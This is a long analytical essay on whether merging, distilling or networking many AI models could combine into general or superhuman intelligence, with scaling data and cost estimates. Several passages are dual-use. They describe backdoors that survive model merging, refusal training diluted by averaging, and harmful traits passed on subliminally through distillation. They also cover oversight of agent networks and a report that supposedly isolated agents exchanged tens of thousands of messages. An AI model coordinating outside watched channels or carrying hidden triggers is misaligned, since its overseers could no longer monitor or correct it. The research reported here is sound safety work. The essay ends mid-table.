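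In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained nine experts from each of seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Five of the experts specialized in branches of mathematics, and the other four in physics, chemistry, biology and code. Nine experts give 511 possible combinations, counting single experts, and the researchers tested all of them for the smaller models and a sample for the larger ones. With four merging methods, this came to 10,866 models.

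They found that the average loss follows a simple formula, where N is the number of weights in the base model and k is the number of experts merged:

loss = L\* + B / N^β + (A / N^γ) / (k + b)

L\*, B, A, b, β and γ are constants fitted to the measurements. The first two terms set a floor that depends on model size, and adding experts can't lower it. Merging reduces the last term, which shrinks roughly as 1/k because b is usually small.

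These are the average losses across the nine subjects for the smallest model and for one 64 times as large:

| Weights in the model | One expert | Nine experts merged | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.816 | 0.739 | 9.5% |
| 32 billion | 0.493 | 0.430 | 12.8% |

Merging all nine small experts lowered the loss by 9.5 per cent, much less than the 40 per cent reduction from using one expert of the larger size. In these tests, merging was still useful as an addition to a larger model.

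The "one expert" column also makes merging look better than it is. It averages the scores of all nine experts, so on a chemistry test, eight of the nine scores come from specialists in other subjects. A merged model can beat that average without beating the chemistry expert at chemistry. Wang and colleagues report that merging approaches the performance of one model fine-tuned on all the subjects together. That is a good result for a method that takes so little compute, but developers can already train the jointly fine-tuned model.

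### What a thousand experts would add

If the remaining gain shrinks as 1/k, merging k experts captures 1 − 1/k of the total possible gain, which is the difference between one expert and an unlimited number. Two experts capture 50 per cent of it, four capture 75 per cent, ten 90 per cent, a hundred 99 per cent and a thousand 99.9 per cent. Going from ten experts to a thousand therefore adds 9.9 percentage points, compared with 50 for adding the second expert.

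The measured curves are similar. Wang and colleagues found that five experts typically gave at least 85 per cent of the improvement that nine gave, and six gave at least 90 per cent. In some of their tests, scores on practical benchmarks levelled off at around three experts.

For the 32-billion-weight model, the table implies that merging a thousand experts instead of nine would lower the loss from 0.430 to about 0.422, or slightly under 2 per cent. The researchers forecast that a nine-expert merge of the 72-billion-weight model would have a loss 6 to 10 per cent lower than the same merge of the 32-billion-weight model. So making the model a bit more than twice as large would lower the loss several times as much as adding 991 experts.

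A thousand experts is far more than anyone tested here. The main experiments stopped at nine, and an additional one showed the same pattern with a pool of 16 subjects, including Japanese and medicine. The formula also describes average performance on a fixed set of subjects. The thousandth expert might add ability in a subject that none of the tests cover, such as Icelandic tax law, and the formula would not count it.

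But the reason for the 1/k pattern suggests that the Icelandic expert wouldn't add much either. If k experts are picked at random from the nine, merged and given a chemistry test, the chance that the chemistry expert is among them is k/9. If it is, it makes up 1/k of the average. The expected share of chemistry expertise is therefore k/9 × 1/k = 1/9 for any k, because adding experts raises the chance of including the right one but dilutes it by the same factor.

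Each expert's changes include some that help generally and some that are peculiar to that expert and harmful elsewhere. Averaging more experts improves the merged model because the peculiar changes cancel, and the harm they do falls as 1/k, where k is the number of experts. The paper's mathematical derivation likewise divides the loss into a floor and a part that shrinks as experts are added. The floor is the loss of a model that has received the average of all the experts' changes, and the shrinking part depends on how much the experts differ from that average.

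When a thousand experts are averaged, the merged model keeps a thousandth of each change the Icelandic expert made. If that expert stored a fact by raising a weight by 0.5, the merged model raises that weight by 0.0005, unless other experts made the same change. A plain average shrinks rare knowledge as much as noise, because each appears in only one expert.

An engineer could raise λ so that every expert keeps its full change, but then the other 999 sets of changes are added at full strength too. If those changes are unrelated, their combined size is about 32 times that of one expert's (the square root of 999), which may move the model well outside the region where merging works. TIES and DARE were designed to reduce this kind of interference. But at 32 billion weights, the four methods in the scaling study were within about 2 per cent of each other once eight experts had been merged, so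 neither seems to be an exception to the pattern. A method that recognised which changes held rare knowledge and kept only those could do much better. The paper's theory doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every expert counts equally.

### Merging in practice

Developers already use merging in released models, though often for a more modest purpose than combining specialists. Yadav and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, and say developers usually average versions of one model that differ in their data, settings or stage of training. These versions are near-copies, and averaging them mainly makes the result more reliable. Cohere's Command A, a 111-billion-weight model released in 2025, is closer to the scenario. Cohere trained separate experts in areas including code, mathematics and multilingual text, merged them, and then trained the merged model further. Hobbyists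 also merge models with free software such as MergeKit, and Song and Zheng note that merged models have topped public leaderboards for open models.

Averaging weights takes very little compute. Averaging ten models with 70 billion weights each takes about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Training Chinchilla, which also has 70 billion weights, took nearly a trillion times as much. In practice, reading the files is the slowest step. They total 1.4 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, which a fast drive can read in several minutes.

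Checking whether the merge worked takes much more compute than the merge itself. Wang and colleagues tested each model on 30 million tokens in each of nine subjects. For a 70-billion-weight model, at two FLOP per weight per token, this test takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or some 50 million times as much compute as the merge. Someone who tries hundreds of combinations has to repeat the test for each one, unless they use shorter tests. The scaling formula can reduce the number of tests, because results for one, two and four experts are enough to predict the rest of the curve fairly well.

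The experts don't take much compute to train either. The chemistry expert's training went through 20,000 worked solutions twice, each at most 16,384 tokens long. Even if every solution had been that long, training the 72-billion-weight version would have taken about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a two-thousandth of Chinchilla's training. Almost all the compute goes into the base model, and anyone can download a base such as Qwen2.5 for free.

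Merging weights therefore takes far less compute than training the models, contrary to the rebuttal's second premise that the two are on a similar scale. The main difficulty for the scenario is access to suitable models. Merging requires the models' weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for their frontier models. Even someone who obtained both companies' weights would have two models with different designs and starting points, which no published method can usefully average at that scale. People can easily merge expert models trained from the same open base model, but the gains level off after about six experts.

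A merged model can also inherit dangerous behaviour from one of its experts. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) found that common merging methods pass on an unsafe expert's bad behaviour along with its skills. *BadMerging* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied deliberate sabotage, mostly in image models. Ordinary backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, tended not to survive because merging scaled them down. But an attacker who planned for the scaling could compromise the whole merged model by supplying just one expert. Merging can also weaken good behaviour. If only one expert in ten has learned to refuse requests for help with weapons, a plain average shrinks the weight changes that taught it to refuse to a tenth of their size. Developers therefore need to test the merged model for safety even if they have already tested each expert.

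## Training one model on the outputs of many

Distillation avoids the matching problem that makes weight merging fail, because the student only has to reproduce its teachers' answers. The two small networks for |x| whose averaged weights gave an output of zero for every input would be equally good teachers, since both compute |x| correctly.

### How the student learns

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Imagine a vocabulary of only three words. A medical teacher and a student both have to continue the sentence "The dose was too":

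| | high | low | late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Student before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Student after some training | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The student's loss at this position is

loss = sum over all words of [teacher's probability × ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)]

Before training, this is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.18. After some training it is about 0.02, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Mathematicians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

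The teacher's probabilities contain more information than ordinary text. A sentence in a medical record shows that the next word was "high", but the teacher's probabilities also show that "low" was twice as plausible as "late". The engineer can train the student without these probabilities, but the student will need more examples. If the teacher completes the sentence a thousand times, it will write "high" about 700 times, and a student trained on those sentences in the ordinary way will end up with roughly the same probabilities.

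Any paying customer of a chatbot can collect its written answers and train a student model on them, even if the student divides text into tokens differently. Token probabilities are harder to get, because companies that sell access to closed models usually return text with at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Training on probabilities also requires the two models to have the same vocabulary, so that their probabilities refer to the same tokens.

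Developers who do have the probabilities often use only some of them. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes an engineering model with four teachers, keeps the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position and lumps the rest together. *Motif 3* (2026) uses only the probability that the teacher gave to the token the student had written at each position.

### Specialists that grade the student's work

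When a student model learns only from its teacher's answers, one error tends to lead to others. If the student makes an arithmetic slip halfway through a dose calculation, for example, it was trained on few examples of how to recover, because the teacher's answers rarely contain that slip.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades them. With several teachers, each round of training goes like this:

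1. The system picks a question and notes its subject.
2. The student writes an answer.
3. The specialist in that subject reads the answer and gives the probability that it would have assigned to each token.
4. The student's weights change so that it becomes more likely to write the tokens its teacher favoured, and less likely to write the others.

In the simplest version, each token's grade is ln(teacher's probability / student's probability). The untrained student in the table would get ln(0.7/0.4), or +0.56, for writing "high" and ln(0.2/0.4), or −0.69, for writing "low".

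These grades are much more detailed than the feedback in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the student may write 5,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. They are also quick to produce, because a model can read a finished text much faster than it can write one. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *MOPD* that the teachers added almost nothing to their training time.

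Ma and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Xiaomi, also ran a controlled comparison of ways to combine specialists. They started with a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token. From it they trained specialists in mathematics, following instructions and repairing software, and then tried to get all three skills into one model. On their scale, 0 is the starting model and 1 is as good as each specialist in its own subject:

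| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the specialists' weights | 0.33 |
| Reinforcement learning in one subject after another | 0.78 |
| Training on the specialists' written answers | 0.82 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.86 |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects together | 0.88 |
| On-policy distillation from the three specialists | 0.94 |

The distilled student closed 91 to 95 per cent of the gap to the specialist in every subject. Task arithmetic did better than its reputation might suggest, but unevenly. It matched the specialist at following instructions but closed only 73 per cent of the gap in mathematics.

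The distillation step took little compute. The student caught up with its teachers after 25,000 to 30,000 examples in each of the two subjects for which the researchers give a figure. If mathematics was similar, that is about 90,000 examples. Even if every one ran to the maximum length, they would total about 4 billion tokens. Each token takes two FLOP per active weight for the student to write, two for the teacher to read, and six for training, so the whole step took at most about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is a five-thousandth of Chinchilla's training. (The specialists took more, since each trained on 150,000 to 175,000 examples, but still only something like a thousandth of Chinchilla's training for all three.)

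### How developers use it

Developers now commonly finish a large language model by training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early form, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills from its R1 series into a general model. For V3.2, a year later, the company trained specialists in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, and used them to generate training data for the final model. (*DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, an article on an experimental version, reports five.) DeepSeek found that models trained on this data scored only slightly below the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

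With V4, DeepSeek switched to having the specialists grade the student's own writing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that more than ten teachers trained a single student, entirely replacing the earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed subjects. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Korean company Upstage used twelve specialists for a 250-billion-weight model, in subjects from mathematics to knowing when not to answer. Motif 3 had seven specialists. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes four specialists that taught a model small enough for a phone. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples.

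Developers rarely say how much of their compute goes into this stage. *DeepSeek V3.2*, a post on a personal blog, puts the compute for that model's reinforcement learning at more than 10 per cent of its pre-training compute. That figure covers more than distillation, so distillation alone presumably took less.

Xiaomi has published the clearest comparison between a large released model and its teachers. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on twelve tests for a model with 309 billion weights. On seven of them, the best teacher was a separately trained specialist:

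| Test | Student before | Best specialist | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench Telecom (customer service) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
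| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student slightly beat the specialist on five of the seven, though its 0.2-point lead on AIME means very little because the test has only 30 problems. On BrowseComp, it gained less than a third of the specialist's advantage. On the five tests outside these seven, Xiaomi had no better teacher than the student's own starting version, and the results were mixed. The student got 4.1 points better at answering hard prompts and 3.9 points worse at creative writing.

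In tests on three sizes of Qwen3.5, *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that a student with several specialist teachers did no better than a student taught by the best single specialist, and gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. The grades for following instructions varied several times more than the grades for mathematics, so they dominated the changes to the student's weights. Scaling the grades down helped. A developer who adds a teacher may therefore have to adjust the influence of all the others.

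### Distilling a thousand specialists

Distillation can preserve a fact that only one specialist model in a thousand has learned, whereas averaging weights dilutes it. Questions about Icelandic tax law go to the Icelandic specialist, and the student trains on that specialist's answer or grade without interference from the other 999 teachers. The fact can still get lost if nobody writes a question that calls for it, or if the student is too small to store everything.

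Adding teachers also doesn't increase the grading for each example. Upstage points out that each answer goes to only one teacher, so the compute for grading depends on the number of answers. Its twelve teachers were too large to fit in the chips' memory together, so the system loaded one at a time and grouped the answers by subject to swap teachers less often. DeepSeek says its software can handle an "effectively unbounded number of teachers".

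If each of a thousand subjects needed 30,000 examples of up to 32,768 tokens, the distillation step for Ma and colleagues' model would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train Chinchilla. This is a rough extrapolation from three subjects. The released models learned from about a dozen teachers at most, and conflicts between subjects could get worse as more subjects are added.

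### Why the teachers usually come from one family

Distillation doesn't require the teacher and student to be trained from the same model, but the on-policy recipes above nearly always use teachers that share the student's starting model. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion weights, that was better at mathematics but hadn't been trained from that starting model. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5 per cent before distillation to 51.6 per cent, whereas the original specialist had raised it to 65.3 per cent. With another version of the loss, the score fell below 1 per cent.

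The trouble seems to be that the outside teacher would have written something quite different from what the student wrote. At the start of training, its divergence from the student was nearly five times as large as the original specialist's. Most of its grades were therefore negative, which marked what the student should avoid but not what it should do instead. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) similarly reports that a teacher's grades are harder to use when the teacher and student favour different next tokens.

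Written answers work better than grades when the models are unrelated. Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned their starting model, which came from Alibaba, partly on answers from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with a different design. The model then learned from specialised models derived from it. An engineer combining unrelated models could probably do the same, starting with written answers and using grades only once the student writes more like its teachers.

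Averaging weights and training on outputs can also be combined. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) averaged the weights of five specialists in images and text, then trained the averaged model with the same five as its teachers. The averaging step requires the specialists to share a common base.

### Whether a student can exceed all its teachers

Distillation can make a student model better than its teachers in three ways, which have very different limits. If it only copied the teachers, the student could never surpass them, and the scenario would need some other route to superintelligence.

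A student model can learn different things from different teachers. One that nearly matches a mathematician, a lawyer and a programmer in their own subjects is more capable overall than any of them, and it may also solve problems that need all three. This breadth is the main gain in the released models and the one the scenario relies on most. In any single subject, though, the student is still limited by its best teacher.

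The student can also average out its teachers' mistakes. Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a model to predict the next move in online games between players rated below 1000, which is roughly beginner level. When the model always played its most probable move, it reached a rating of about 1500.

Suppose players find the best move in a position 40 per cent of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six mistakes, so each mistake comes up 10 per cent of the time. A student that learns these frequencies and always plays the most common move will be right every time. But if the players who go wrong all make the same mistake, that mistake comes up 60 per cent of the time and the student always makes it. The effect therefore depends on teachers who make different mistakes. When the researchers trained the model on games by players rated up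 to 1500, whose play varied less, it no longer outperformed them.

A follow-up by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), moved from chess to language models that learned from simulated experts, each with part of an artificial collection of facts. The paper examines how models can average out the experts' errors and also combine their facts to answer questions that none of the experts could. Combining facts in this way is very close to what the scenario requires, but an artificial collection of facts is far simpler than medicine or law.

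Averaging out errors probably contributes little to the released models described here, because their developers usually send each question to one specialist, with no other teacher's answers to offset its mistakes.

The third way is more reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer even when no teacher would have written it. Xiaomi added such a reward to its teachers' grades, which may explain some of the small leads in the table. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same addition in MiMo-V2.5 as a way to keep any one teacher from limiting the student. Upstage left the reward out because it aimed to match twelve strong specialists, and training was simpler and faster without it.

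A developer can also repeat the cycle by turning the student into new specialists and distilling those. Xiaomi's report predicts a "self-reinforcing improvement cycle". Ma and colleagues tried one more round, in mathematics and following instructions. The new specialists scored 1.03 on the earlier scale, slightly above the first set, and the new student rose from 0.94 to 0.99. The student's gain was much smaller than in the first round, and it was still slightly behind the original specialists. Distillation collects the specialists' abilities in one model, but new ability in this cycle comes mainly from the reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer.

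### What it costs to copy an ability

Copying an ability can be very cheap once another model has it. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca by fine-tuning a small Meta model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for the examples and spent under $100 on training. In *s1* (January 2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $20 at $3 per chip-hour. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from about 27 to 50 per cent.

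A thousand worked solutions can't contain much mathematics, so the Qwen model must have known most of it already. It probably picked up the habit of reasoning at length from Gemini. Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style. People rated their answers highly, but the models hardly improved on tests of facts that the training examples didn't cover. Using a better base model helped more than adding imitation data. These prices therefore leave out the largest expense, a base model good enough to learn from the examples.

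AI companies say that rivals now copy them on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange included 2,000 tokens of output, the collection would have cost about $480,000 at $15 per million tokens. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress that month. These are accusations by competitors, and they don't show how much the rivals' models improved. DeepSeek had denied an earlier version of the charge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that the company didn't intentionally include OpenAI's output in the last phase of pre-training for V3, and that the data came from the web. But the web contains plenty of chatbot-written text, so a model can learn from rivals' models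 without anyone planning it.

Collecting a frontier model's outputs costs much less than creating the model. To combine the abilities of several closed models, someone would need a strong base model, enough good questions, and access to the closed models for long enough to ask them. They wouldn't need the closed models' weights or the budget to train them all again.

### Traits that pass on unnoticed

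A student model can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write only lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, apparently because the hidden pattern depends on their having similar weights. It could therefore occur when developers distil specialists into a student that shares their base model. Most of these experiments used a single teacher, so it isn't clear how strongly a trait in one specialist out of twelve would affect the student, but reading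 the training data wouldn't be enough to rule out an effect.

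## Many models working together without merging

Models can also work together without merging or distillation, by dividing up a job and sending each other text. A developer doesn't need to see inside the models or train anything new, so they can build such a group today from models that rival companies sell.

### The patchwork hypothesis

In December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and four colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* that a group like this could reach general intelligence before any single model does. By artificial general intelligence, or AGI, they mean a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. They point out that individual models have patchy abilities. The same model may reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. If different agents have different gaps, a network that sends each task to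 the most suitable agent could have far fewer gaps than any of its members. (An agent is a model set up to act over many steps, usually with tools such as web search.)

Their example is a financial report. Agent A splits the request into tasks. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results. The group can produce an analysis that no member could have produced alone.

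But these agents differ mainly in their tools. A developer could give all the tools to one agent, and many commercial assistants already search, read documents and run code. Sharing tools is easier than combining what different models have learned.

The researchers expect such networks mainly for economic reasons. A frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still be slightly cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to produce countless specialised agents and software that routes work between them. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, rather than something one company had built. Common standards for connecting agents, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, make such networks easier to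 build.

I find this a convincing reason to expect many specialised agents, but a weaker reason to expect them to outdo the best single model. Customers choose a cheap specialist mostly for jobs that a frontier model could also do at a higher price. A group outdoes the best model only where its members can do something that model can't.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a forerunner of this hypothesis, "Comprehensive AI Services", in 2019. He argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many coordinated services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent. The DeepMind researchers worry especially about networks that nobody designed. A company that builds a modular system can add safeguards as it goes, but a network of separately owned agents has no single developer to do that. Such a network might gain abilities gradually, or suddenly if somebody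 introduced a much better program for coordinating existing agents. It might not even need a coordinator, because agents could borrow or buy skills from one another.

### Whether anyone would notice

Developers mostly test models one at a time, so every agent could test below the level of AGI while the network was above it. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. Overseers could also track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. Another sign would be stable clusters of agents with heavy traffic between them, which the researchers call "intelligence cores". But there may be no clear moment when a network becomes AGI, and the researchers see a significant risk that people won't recognise it immediately.

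They also think separate agents could be easier to oversee than one large network. Nobody can easily read the reasoning inside a large network, but overseers can log the messages between agents and slow or stop the traffic. This works only if the agents keep to channels that people are watching. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, which is evidence that copies of a model can coordinate unprompted.

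*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models mathematically how coordination might start. In the model, agents meet in pairs and each chooses to go or to defer. If both go, each scores −1, and if both defer, each scores 3. If only one goes, it scores 6 and the other scores 2. Agents that choose at random average 2.5, while agents that settle into complementary roles average 4. They work out their roles from noisy records of what they and their partners did before, and each new action adds to those records.

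Roles take hold once this feedback passes a threshold, which is more likely when records last longer and agents can read them more clearly. Roles can then appear one after another or in a sudden cascade. Puelma Touzel calculates that patterns in the records would show which to expect, early enough for the platform's operator to weaken the feedback. The paper applies this to patchwork AGI, but the agents it models learn only when to go and when to defer. The warning signs come from theory and simulation, so it isn't clear that they would work on a real network of agents with many different skills.

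### How much a second opinion adds

A group of models can divide a job into parts, as in the financial report, or they can all attempt the same question and pool their answers. Pooling helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, as with the chess model that learned from beginners' games.

Suppose n models each estimate the right dose of a drug, and their estimates are too high about as often as they are too low. Let s² be the variance of one model's errors, meaning the average of its squared errors. Let r be the correlation between any two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the group's average is then

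s² × (r + (1 − r) / n)

The formula comes from squaring the average error, which is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring the sum gives n terms in which an error is multiplied by itself, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) terms in which one model's error is multiplied by another's, each worth r × s² on average. Dividing the total of these terms by n² gives the formula.

With r = 0, ten models have a variance of 0.1 × s², a reduction of 90 per cent. With r = 0.5, they have a variance of (0.5 + 0.05) × s², so the reduction is only 45 per cent. Adding more models shrinks the second term towards zero but never touches the first:

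| Correlation of errors | Reduction with ten models | Most that any number of models can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 31.5% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 20% |

The benefit is even smaller when measured in units of insulin, which a doctor would care about. If one model's typical error is 10 units and r is 0.5, using ten models reduces it to about 7.4 units, and using a million reduces it to about 7.1.

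Voting has a similar limit. If eleven models are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. But if every model gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, and each gets 87.5 per cent of the others right, each is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the majority can't be right more than 80 per cent of the time, however many models vote.

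This limit doesn't apply when models divide up a job, because the gain then comes from each model doing something different. But they still need to check the work, and a reviewer that would have made the same mistake probably won't catch it.

### How alike the models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

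Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models also shared more errors even when they came from different companies. According to the researchers' regression on the first dataset, two average models from different companies share a wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. This rises to about 74 per cent when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. So the models that someone would most want in a group add less independent judgment than one would expect from models built by different companies. Common training data is one likely reason.

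Part of the agreement may come from errors in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as making the same mistake, and stronger models will do this more often. I doubt this explains most of the result, because almost all pairs agreed more than chance would predict, including pairs of weak models.

These agreement rates aren't the r in the formula. The closest figure comes from a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers subtracted their own ratings from the models' and found that, for a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences had a correlation of about 0.65. With that correlation, ten models would reduce the variance by less than a third. The true correlation may be lower, since any quirk in the human ratings affects every model's differences and makes the models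 look more alike.

Shared errors also affect models that grade each other. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It also underrated stronger models, because it couldn't recognise right answers to questions it got wrong. If one model makes a group's final decisions, its ability therefore partly limits the group, unless the group has some outside check, such as running code to test it.

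Evidence about open-ended questions is less clear. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 prompts with no single right answer and collected 50 responses per prompt from each. The researchers converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. The researchers warn that a group of models may be less diverse than it looks.

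In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same prompt will look fairly similar. They measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found a typical similarity of 70 to 72 per cent, about the same as the bottom of Jiang's range. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 80 per cent similarity, which Jiang's paper had treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang's pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. River metaphors also made up 80.5 per cent of their own sample of 750 responses from 15 newer models.

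The critics found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied responses, so a developer may be able to restore some diversity without retraining. They also object that the original study didn't compare models with people. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did, and it found that models' creative answers were much more alike than people's. But similar metaphors aren't mistakes, so the exam results are better evidence of how well models can correct each other.

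### Where groups help and where they hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim (a different Kim), Gu and colleagues (2025), is the largest controlled comparison of groups with single agents. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked alone and in four types of group. In one type, the members worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the others, a coordinator directed the work, the members debated as equals, or the group did some of both. All the systems had the same tools and instructions, and the researchers tried to give one agent as much computation as a whole group. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement.

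The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate, so a rise from 30 to 45 per cent would count as +50 per cent:

| Task | One agent's success rate | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information online | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line computer work | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
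| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

Across all the tasks and types of group, the average change was −0.3 per cent.

Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can work on at the same time. One agent can look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at operations. A Minecraft plan is harder to split because each step depends on the last. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. A coordinated group had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. But looking up the recipe took only a moment and every agent could already see the inventory, so the extra agents used up the budget on messages.

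Each of these groups consisted of one model running several times with different assignments. The gain on the financial task came from searching in several directions at once, not from combining what different models know. The result shows that organisation can help a lot, but it supports the patchwork hypothesis less strongly than the task's similarity to the DeepMind researchers' own example suggests.

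Kim and colleagues also found that groups stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of a task alone. This rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks. It is still tentative because it rests on only six kinds of task, and the statistical evidence weakens considerably once the analysis accounts for this small number. If the rule holds, groups will lose their advantage on any given task as individual models improve, but they may still help with harder tasks, where single models fail more often.

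Larger groups don't seem to be the answer. The researchers tried up to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and weaker model, performance peaked at seven. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a coordinator, the gains tailed off after five. The number of turns, meaning separate steps of reasoning and response, grew faster than the number of agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 157 turns for ten agents, 22 times the single agent's 7.2. For a thousand agents it gives about 400,000, or 400 turns each. That last figure is not a reliable forecast, because the researchers fitted the curve to much smaller groups, and a large network would presumably use a hierarchy so that most agents never had to talk to each other. Still, the rapid growth in turns shows why adding agents to a simple group soon stops working.

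### Mixing models or repeating the best one

Experiments with different models test the catastrophe scenario better than experiments with copies. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several open models answer each question, then had further models read all the answers and write improved ones. The mixture scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares responses to everyday requests, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.5 per cent.

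*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the benefit came from using different models. A mixture of the same six open models scored 59.1 per cent. The best of the six scored 53.1 per cent alone. When the same final model combined six answers from that one model, the score rose to 65.7 per cent. Much of the benefit apparently came from having several attempts to choose from and combine, and the weaker models lowered the average quality of those attempts.

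The researchers then tried three small specialists, in general knowledge, code and mathematics. I have added the averages, and the third row, which needs no mixing at all, comes from picking out each specialist's score in its own subject:

| System | General knowledge | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single model with the best average | 60.9 | 49.5 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
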